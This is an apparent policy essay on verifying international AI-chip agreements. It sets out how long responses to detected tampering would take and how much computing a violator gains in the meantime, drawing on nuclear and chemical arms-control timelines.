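# After tampering with AI chips is detected: how long a response takes and what the violator keeps

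## What does an inspection of governed AI chips find, and what does it leave undone?

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would put the most powerful AI chips under supervision. Each *governed chip* would carry a mechanism that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip, under rules the parties have agreed on. Because the owner has physical possession of the chip and may want to defeat the mechanism, inspectors would visit data centres from time to time to look for signs of tampering.

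No AI agreement with inspections of this kind is in force. Researchers have proposed most of the schemes, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places the international ones at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The United States and China have got only as far as talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief announcement that doesn't mention chip inspections. The dialogue had started by 11 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

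### What a training run leaves behind

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. Chips run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. The result is a file. Ansari notes that the file can reach terabytes for a frontier model (one of the most capable), which may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to notice. Unlike enriched uranium, though, the file can be copied by anyone with access to it.

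During training, developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a *checkpoint*, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Training can resume from a checkpoint on the same chips or on others. A checkpoint from late in a run is also a working model, though usually weaker than the finished one.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds, so a developer can reach the same total quickly with many chips or slowly with fewer. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and attaches extra duties to it. But the figures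 come from the developers themselves. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the figures, which governed chips are largely meant to provide.

*Inference* means running a trained model to get outputs from it, as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that because inference needs relatively few chips, supervisors would have to watch virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was using a model for a forbidden purpose.

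### Why the chips are the point of control

Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, are information and spread easily. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their case for hardware mechanisms on this difference in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Ansari adds that large training runs draw a conspicuous amount of power and that operations can be counted.

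Few companies can make the chips, which also makes them easier to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. An agency that watched these few factories could follow each new chip from fabrication to the data centre.

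This advantage may not last. Better algorithms reach a given level of performance with less computing power each year, developers are learning to spread training over distant sites, and chipmaking may spread to more countries. Ansari estimates that these trends could erode the advantage by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. A more basic limit applies even today, because controlling the chips doesn't give anyone control over what they produce once it exists as a file.

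### What a governed chip does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed design, called flexHEG, that puts a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both inside a protective enclosure. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, so it has access to the data and instructions going in and out. It can count the work done and sign statements about it with a secret key held inside the enclosure. Guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. A rival government could then check the claim without seeing trade or military secrets.

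All of this is worth only as much as the enclosure. Someone who got at the key could sign false statements.

Nobody has yet built a production version of the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but say early ones may have to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that if the mechanism were integrated into the hardware, it would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work until the new chips displaced the old ones in frontier development. Retrofitting a separate component to existing chips could be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to detach.

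### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) classifies agreements by whether the guarantee processor only reports or can also intervene. In a *verification-based agreement*, the chip only reports. Its owner can run anything on it, but the other parties expect signed statements showing that the owner kept to the agreed norms. The hardware does not stop an owner who breaks the norms or stops supplying statements. The prospect of retaliation is supposed to deter the owner, and that retaliation would probably include the other states ending their own compliance.

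In a *rule-enforcing agreement* (Aarne and Petrie call it "ruleset-based"), the chip itself blocks forbidden work. For example, it might halt any training run above a set number of FLOP unless the model had passed certain safety checks. New rules would take effect only after all participating states, or a large share of them, had cryptographically signed the update. Either kind of agreement could add an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. The chip would then stop working unless an authority renewed the licence.

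Aarne and Petrie keep inspections in both kinds of agreement because they doubt that the first rule-enforcing chips states seriously rely on will be anywhere near perfect, though they grant that perfect ones could make inspectors unnecessary. They also doubt that rules can cover everything, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people later do with the result.

They think the verification-based kind would often be more stable. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the honest side can abandon the limits at once, whereas under enforced rules it might first have to work out how to unlock its own chips while the cheater pulled ahead. They accept that an agreement that only verifies would be dangerous if a short burst of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage. They find this implausible because, with verification in close to real time, the burst would have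 to succeed within perhaps hours. That reasoning does not apply to an agreement that depends on visits every few months to find out whether the chips' reports are genuine.

### Tamper evidence and tamper response

*Tamper evidence* means that physical interference with a device leaves a lasting sign that an inspector can detect, as with the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. *Tamper response* means that the device reacts automatically to interference, for example by deleting the key it needs to start. A cash box that sprays its banknotes with dye when a thief forces the lid has this feature.

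According to Petrie and Aarne, whether tamper evidence is enough depends on what the parties want to guarantee. It is enough to verify past use, provided that nobody could interfere with many devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use also needs tamper response, because otherwise the owner could break open the enclosure and keep using the device without the restrictions. Tamper evidence alone deters only owners who need to keep their cheating secret.

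One reason to settle for evidence of tampering is engineering. An enclosure that only has to show damage can probably do without a battery and a self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to be simpler and faster to build. The seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring would need fairly little adaptation. A device that destroys itself must almost never do so by mistake, because the owner would lose a working and very expensive chip.

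The larger difficulty is that the parties to such an agreement are states, and a state that wants to cheat has its own laboratories and unlimited access to its own chips. Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that states probably can defeat them, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers among the open challenges. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also counts anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

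Ansari turns this weakness into a design principle by asking who is attacking a chip, rather than simply whether the chip is tamper-proof. Against companies and non-state groups, the protection has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a state, it has to ensure that cheating leaves traces, because even a very capable state could not plausibly afford to break into thousands of chips one at a time. The right standard is then "tamper-evident assurance", on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's seals, cameras and material accounts are there to reveal diversion, which the agency cannot physically prevent.

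This argument is persuasive about hardware, but the nuclear comparison is weaker, for reasons Ansari gives. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and has no enforcement power of its own, and model weights, unlike fissile material, can be copied. An inspector who learns late that a state has diverted uranium still has a definite quantity of metal to look for.

### A periodic inspection

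The scheme that Aarne and Petrie sketch starts with a register of who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors draw a random sample from the register and go to the site. They check that the registered owner still has each sampled chip, and they examine its enclosure and seals for signs of tampering. To support these visits, the chips might log when they were powered down, and the owner would have to explain those gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras might also film the racks between visits. The inspectors would then report their findings, presumably to the international body in charge of the agreement.

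Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to detect large-scale tampering. If inspectors examine each chip with probability *p*, and the owner has opened *n* of them, the chance that at least one opened chip lands in the sample is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie apply this arithmetic to quality checks at the factory, where testing one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. If a site visit covers one chip in a hundred and 300 have been opened, inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise the damage. Illicit training at the frontier would take far more than 300 chips.

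Physical inspection is the closest to ready of all the mechanisms in these proposals. Ansari rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals mainly with export controls, classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven and a kill switch in only four.

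The register is incomplete, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Inspectors who visit registered chips learn nothing about the unregistered ones.

If inspectors find broken seals, they know that someone opened the enclosures, probably since the last visit. They may not know what the chips computed afterwards, because the chips' own records are now suspect. Tamper evidence, by definition, does not affect how a chip runs, so unless the design adds some response, the chips keep working while the inspectors report to their superiors. If the owner has been training a forbidden model, its weights already exist, at least as checkpoints, and copies may be in another building or another country, where a modest number of chips could run them.

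Aarne and Petrie focus on detection and assume that retaliation can deter any detectable violation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutting down the whole facility the reliable last resort, because its operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. But they assess only technical feasibility, and here the operator may be the violator. The breakout window, the time the violator has for illicit use, stays open until somebody confirms the finding, decides on a response and puts it into effect.

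## Why does the breakout window end only when a response takes effect?

After someone finds a broken seal, the breakout window stays open until a response stops the chips or makes their work worthless to the owner.

The window begins with the *detection delay*, which runs from the start of illicit use to the first sign that something is wrong. The rest is the *response lag*, which runs from that sign until a response takes effect. Split into its stages, the window is:

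breakout window = detection delay + confirmation + decision + action

The amount of computing the violator gets out of the window is:

illicit compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × breakout window

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

### What more frequent inspections can shorten

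Suppose inspectors visit at regular intervals and always recognise tampering when they see it. If illicit use starts at a random moment between two visits, the detection delay is at most the whole interval and averages half of it. A violator who knows the schedule will start just after the inspectors leave, so a cautious planner should assume a delay of the whole interval.

Surprise visits prevent the violator from gaining time by choosing when to start, but they don't make detection faster on average. If visits come at completely random times, 60 days apart on average, the expected wait is 60 days whenever the violator starts, and there is no guaranteed maximum. If each visit has only a 50% chance of finding the tampering, the average delay grows by one full interval.

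Doubling the number of visits therefore halves the detection delay but doesn't change the other three terms. An agency that inspected every day would still have to wait for its governments to act.

Inspections could catch tampering before the breakout window starts, an advantage the formula leaves out. The window starts with illicit use, and tampering may come well before that. An owner who must open thousands of enclosures needs time to do it, and inspectors who arrive during that work could find the damage before any forbidden training begins. Part of the response lag would then pass before the violator had gained anything. It is unclear how much warning this would give, since Petrie and Aarne could not firmly estimate the cost of defeating even one enclosure.

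### An illustrative calculation

This example uses assumed numbers to show how the terms combine. A violator has 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Inspectors see the first sign after 30 days. Confirmation then takes 14 days, the decision 30 and the action 7.

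| Stage | Length | Days since illicit use began | Illicit compute so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 30 days | 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Confirmation | 14 days | 44 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Decision | 30 days | 74 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Action | 7 days | 81 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The violator does 63% of its computing after the first sign of tampering. Doubling the number of inspections would cut the detection delay to 15 days and the total to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a reduction of less than a fifth. Even perfect monitoring, with no detection delay, would leave the violator 51 days to do about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

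The example also assumes that the violator computes at the same rate throughout, which may understate how much of the illicit compute falls within the response lag. An owner who hopes to stay hidden might use only some of the chips, and has much less reason to hold back once caught. If the violator trains on 10,000 chips for the 30 days before detection and on all 100,000 for the 51 days after, about 94% of the illicit compute falls within the lag. Detection could instead frighten the violator into stopping, but an agreement can't count on that because it would be the violator's choice.

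### How quickly chips pass a proposed treaty limit

Whether a breakout window of 81 days is too long depends on the *breakout time*, which is how long the violator needs to produce the forbidden model. A response is timely only if the breakout window is shorter than the breakout time. Calculating the breakout time requires defining what is forbidden.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it could be done safely. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

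The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of breakout. They calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

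Larger clusters are much faster. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, the time to reach a given total is:

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These times are on the long side. Scher and colleagues assume that developers reach 50% utilisation and train with less precise numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. On those assumptions, 100,000 chips would pass the draft's limit in under three hours and 1,000 chips in about 12 days.

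A response that takes 81 days from the start of illicit use would be in time for only three of the nine combinations in the table: 1,000 chips aiming for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 chips aiming for 10²⁶. To keep a violator below 10²⁴ FLOP for 81 days, an agreement would have to limit the violator to about 360 chips.

The speed of the response matters most when breakout takes about 29 days, while a slow response is good enough when it takes years. If breakout takes 29 days and the first sign comes after 30, the run is already over and no government can prevent it. With continuous monitoring, a government that acted within four weeks would be in time but one that took 51 days would be too late, so in that case each week saved on confirming or deciding could change the outcome.

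If breakout takes seven hours, people could not confirm the finding, deliberate and still respond in time. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but 100,000 chips would have passed the limit by then. It also provides for continuous on-site monitoring and possibly for remote deactivation. Remote deactivation would help only if someone could use it without waiting for a meeting. When breakout is this fast, the parties have to decide on the response beforehand, for instance by building chips that disable themselves or by giving someone a standing order to cut the power.

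Small clusters leave governments more time, but they are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect undeclared data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

### Passing the limit is not the same as gaining a dangerous model

Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as guesses and deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A state that broke the limit in seven hours would have used a third as much compute. It would have violated the treaty but might have gained nothing beyond what it could already download.

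If the danger begins only at 10²⁶ FLOP or beyond, even 100,000 chips would need a month or more to reach it, which gives human institutions some chance to respond in time. That would support Aarne and Petrie's view that near-real-time verification would leave too little time for a decisive burst of cheating. The seven-hour figure is consistent with their view only if the dangerous level is far above the legal one, and nobody knows what the dangerous level is.

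A violator can also save time by starting from an existing model. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train as of mid-2025, and anyone can obtain the weights of many of them. With 100,000 chips, a violator would pass the draft's limit on further training of such models, 10²³ FLOP, in about 42 minutes. Better training methods shorten the time too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of performance fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 29 days today would take about 10 days next year and three the year after. Their draft would restrict research on better methods largely for this reason.

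### Breakout time in nuclear diplomacy

The idea of breakout time comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, explain that analysts can estimate this time from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants, and that inspectors can then use the estimate to decide how often to visit.

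The best-known use of the concept is the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers. It limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its uranium stockpile to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The year was meant to give other governments time to establish what was happening, consult one another and act if Iran expelled the inspectors or started enriching beyond the limits. The negotiators assumed that governments respond slowly and lengthened the breakout time to allow for it.

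Two features of nuclear programmes made this workable. Engineers can calculate the rate of enrichment, and having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. A state with enough uranium also still has to build the weapon, which adds a margin that the one-year figure leaves out. A training run has much less margin at the end, since its final checkpoint is already a working model.

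Slow breakout may also explain why some failures by nuclear inspectors did not lead to a weapon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems. An earlier system, which focused on facilities that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Other governments still discovered each of those weapons programmes, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon, though Iraq came close. Had a bomb taken a month to build instead of years, the same failures could have let a state finish one undetected.

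Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone could derive an inspection schedule for AI in this way. There is no mature science for predicting a model's capabilities from the computing power that went into it, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly. They conclude that governed chips should block forbidden work rather than just help deter it. If blocking worked reliably, it would remove the delay, but it requires far more of the hardware than tamper evidence does.

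Another option is to lengthen the breakout time, as the Iran deal did. Several provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would do this. The draft allows the coalition to cap annual production of AI chips so that no member can stockpile them and then withdraw. It concentrates chips in a limited number of places, where other states could more easily disable them. It also permits restrictions on the connections between chips, so that a cluster could answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to training.

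Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that these measures may not be enough, because a country that already has the chips could break out quickly. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. Whether they are right depends on how fast governments act, which verification technology can't determine.

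### A proposal to make AI breakout take two to three years

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, would apply the Iran deal's design directly to AI. It would set the permitted level of AI so low that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to a gravely dangerous system, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

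The limit would be adjustable. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the supervising authority could lower the limit and order owners to destroy the weights of any model above it. The authority could also reduce the number of chips that any one owner may hold. Stricter limits on chips and on models are partly interchangeable, because either one slows a violator down.

The main reason for the proposal is that AI now helps build its successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system would take less time than the fifth before it. A limit that permits only harmless models could still be too high if a violator could get from those models to a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

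The other reason is uncertainty about the actual breakout time. The proposal aims for three years in order to secure one, which is meant to be enough for slow institutions to react. The other two years are a safety margin. On this argument, aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one and getting four months. A true breakout time of one year would be more than four times as long as the 81-day window in the example.

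It is sensible to set limits on computing power by working backwards from how quickly governments can act, and most proposals for such limits don't do this. The figures are much less well supported. The acceleration that motivates the proposal also makes breakout time hard to estimate. The safety margin covers an error of about a factor of three, but the argument doesn't rule out a factor of ten. The choice of one year is admittedly somewhat arbitrary (one reason offered is that many organisations hold their top-level meetings annually), and the list of models to destroy is based on instinct.

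The authority also could not push anyone below the level of the models that people have already downloaded, because destroying the weights of the leading models would leave those copies intact. The proposal puts the best downloadable models six to eight months behind the frontier, and fully self-improving AI one to two years ahead of it at the current rate of progress. Destroying every closed model would therefore gain roughly six to eight months. Most of any further increase would have to come from restricting chips and research, so the target depends on the part of the scheme that is hardest to negotiate.

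### Detecting a violation in time to deny its benefit

In the 1970s, during negotiations with the Soviet Union over long-range missiles, American officials were already judging arms-control treaties by whether they left time to respond. They called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could be highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to offset the threat. Woolf (2010) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the Reagan administration thought this standard too lax and adopted "effective verification", which also covered violations without military importance that might call for a political response. In practice, Woolf observes, officials defending a treaty before the Senate made the two standards sound much the same.

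The usual definition comes from Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, who was defending a 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes him as saying that the United States would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

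Nitze's definition requires that a violation be detected early enough for a response to deny the violator what it stood to gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) expresses this requirement as an inequality for a pause in AI development: the detection delay plus the response delay must be less than the time a rival needs to catch up.

The stages of verification that Woolf describes match the terms of the breakout window fairly well. Monitoring produces the data. In confirmation, analysts work out what the data show, and political leaders judge whether it amounts to a violation. In the last phase, which Woolf calls resolution, the government decides what to do. It may first ask the other side for an explanation, then adjust its own forces, and in the extreme case leave the treaty. With missiles, a government usually had time to take these steps in order. A violator with 100,000 chips can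 perform another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each day the government waits for an explanation.

Missile treaties could tolerate late detection because a small violation rarely changed the balance between two very large arsenals. In early 1990 the United States learned that three East European countries had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type that the 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. According to Hafemeister, there were 72 missiles, which the Soviet Union had not declared. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. Although the deadline for eliminating the missiles had passed, they could still be counted, and their owners could still destroy them.

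Nobody can yet apply Nitze's test to AI with similar confidence, because it requires judging which violations are significant. Analysts can estimate what 72 missiles add to an arsenal, but they have no comparable method for an extra 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials would therefore have to decide how urgent a violation was without knowing what the violator stood to gain. James Baker's addition also applies to AI, since a series of small runs, each of little importance, could improve a model step by step.

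Woolf notes another limitation of the standard, which is that judging a treaty verifiable doesn't mean the United States can or will respond to a violation. During the Cold War, many analysts expected the United States to do nothing even about Soviet cheating it had detected, for lack of either the military means or the political will. The American strategist Fred Iklé had raised the problem in 1961 by asking what comes after detection. Under the test in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), a treaty is effectively verifiable only if the parties also have remedies they can apply quickly enough to reverse the damage.

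New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. An AI agreement would therefore have to revive a standard that the two largest nuclear powers no longer apply to each other's arsenals, and meet it within weeks or days.

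## How long does it take to confirm that an anomaly is a violation?

A broken seal on a governed chip will often have an innocent explanation, such as a technician having opened the enclosure to repair it. A serial number may not match the register because a technician copied it wrongly while replacing a failed chip. Inspectors could also estimate how much computing a data centre has done from its power use, and to be safe they would assume that its chips run very efficiently. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an honest owner with less efficient chips might then be unable to account for all the computing in the estimate.

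Checks on data produce fewer false alarms. They compare *hashes*, short codes calculated from the contents of files. Altering a file changes its hash. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check that an AI company trained and ran a model as agreed. It puts the false alarm rate at zero for most kinds of cheating, because an honest company's hashes should always match. Hardware faults can still corrupt a calculation, but this is rare. Baker and colleagues cite one study that found up to roughly 1 memory error of this kind per billion hours of operation, and another that found up to roughly 30. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 devices running nonstop would produce only about two errors a month, and repeating the calculation would expose them.

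An agreement that relies on tamper evidence depends on physical inspection, though, and a hash can't explain why an enclosure is open.

### Why most first alarms are false

In an illustrative case, inspectors examine 500 chips a month, and each chip has a 0.1% chance of showing damage for an innocent reason. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, so an honest owner would face one every two or three months on average.

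Suppose also that a violation is under way in 1% of months and raises an alarm 90% of the time. Over 1,000 months, inspectors would get 9 alarms from the 10 months with a violation and about 390 from the 990 honest ones. An alarm would therefore mean a violation only about 2% of the time. A second, independent test that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest owners changes the picture:

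| Evidence so far | Months with a violation (of 10) | Honest months (of 990) | Chance that the violation is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 9 | 390 | 2% |
| Positive second test | 8.6 | 3.9 | 69% |
| Positive third test of the same quality | 8.1 | 0.04 | 99.5% |

If a test takes a week, the violator with 100,000 chips from the earlier example performs another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the result arrives. Requiring a positive result every time also lets some violators go, in this case about two of the ten.

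Acting sooner means accusing more innocent owners. Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, *L* the harm from waiting if it is, and *W* the harm from acting against an innocent owner. Acting at once is better than waiting when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. For acting at once to be better, *L* would have to be more than about 43 times *W* after the first alarm, but only more than about half of *W* after a positive second test. A mild, reversible measure might therefore make sense on the first alarm, while an attack on the data centre would not.

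The second test helps this much only if it is independent of the first. A test that reads the opened chip's records isn't independent, because whoever opened the chip may have forged them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: the chips' security features, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several.

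Inspectors can also learn more from the first visit by counting the broken seals. In the example, the chance of finding three or more innocently damaged chips among 500 is only 1.4%. If inspectors raised an alarm only when they found at least three, and still caught 90% of violations, an alarm would be real about two times in five instead of one in fifty, with no added delay. An owner who had opened thousands of enclosures would probably leave far more than three in the sample. The weak point is the assumption that innocent damage affects chips one at a time, because a bad batch of seals or a careless repair crew could damage dozens at once.

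### Agreed steps from anomaly to finding

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis there and don't specify what should follow. But Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful steps for ambiguous findings.

The mildest step is to ask the other side for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts set up before anything goes wrong. If that doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious site by sampling more chips, interviewing more employees and running new tests. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts a nuclear facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as useful because it gives owners a reason to keep their records in order.

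More intrusive methods come next. A compliance test would normally output only a yes or a no, to protect the owner's secrets. The two sides could agree to let it reveal more, then let the owner's employees check what the owner has declared, and eventually let foreign inspectors read the code. That last step gives up the confidentiality that made the agreement acceptable, so even an innocent owner will resist it.

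In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya adds that the steps must have an agreed ending, and that the procedure should be one that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". A cheat who can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from detection. But if governments treat every bug as deliberate, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, but leaves the design of the procedure as an open question.

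It is hard to say how long confirmation takes, because some anomalies may never have a clear explanation. The parties can agree on a deadline for a verdict, but they can't guarantee that the verdict will be right.

Cankaya's proposed system could at least shorten the investigation by collecting evidence before an alarm. Devices on the data centre's network would continuously record hashes of the traffic, while the owner kept the traffic itself. After an alarm, inspectors could demand any part of the traffic and compare it with the hashes, which would reveal any changes the owner had made.

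This stage is also neglected outside AI. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports that the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions, and that the treaty's inspectors have held exercises. The procedure for consultation and clarification, which should come between detection and inspection whenever possible, has had far less attention in almost 30 years.

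### Time limits in the chemical and nuclear rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable. Under its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has 10 days to answer a request for clarification. Without waiting for the answer, the accuser can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place on the other state's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

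The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets time limits for the rest of the process. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. If it disputes the boundary of the site, it can keep them out for up to 108 hours after they land. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, and must deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. These periods add up to eleven and a half days, not counting travel. The draft final report can take up to 20 days after the inspection ends, by which time 100,000 chips would have performed almost 10²⁶ FLOP since the notice. The council must review the final report as soon as it arrives, but has no deadline for deciding whether anyone broke the treaty.

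Inspectors can enter a site sooner if the state has already declared it. They must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and at most kinds of declared facility the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours. Similar rules would presumably apply to registered data centres. It is uncertain how well states would meet any of the deadlines, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

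The nuclear rules vary more. In states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, inspectors can visit nearly any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. They need only two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already inspecting. In other states, the agency must ask for a *special inspection* when a state's explanations are inadequate. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare access essential and urgent, but the rules set no deadline. In the best-known case, which Scher and colleagues mention, intelligence from member states led the agency to request a special inspection in North Korea on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 1 April, 51 days after the request, the board found it in breach of its obligations, though inspectors had still not seen the sites.

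The 2015 Iran deal limited such disputes to 24 days. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access to a suspicious site. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the American and European members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics thought 24 days too long, but nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles that a clean-up has missed. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because a finished computation leaves no such residue and the owner can erase a chip's memory in moments. The damaged enclosure is more durable evidence if the owner can't get rid of the chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with the risk of disposal by counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

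The draft also sets shorter deadlines than the chemical treaty. A state would have five days to answer a request for clarification. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a commentary on that part of the draft, says that even five days may be too long because digital developments spread so quickly. If the coalition's Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours.

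| Procedure | Time limit | Computing by 100,000 chips in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: answer to a request for clarification | 10 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
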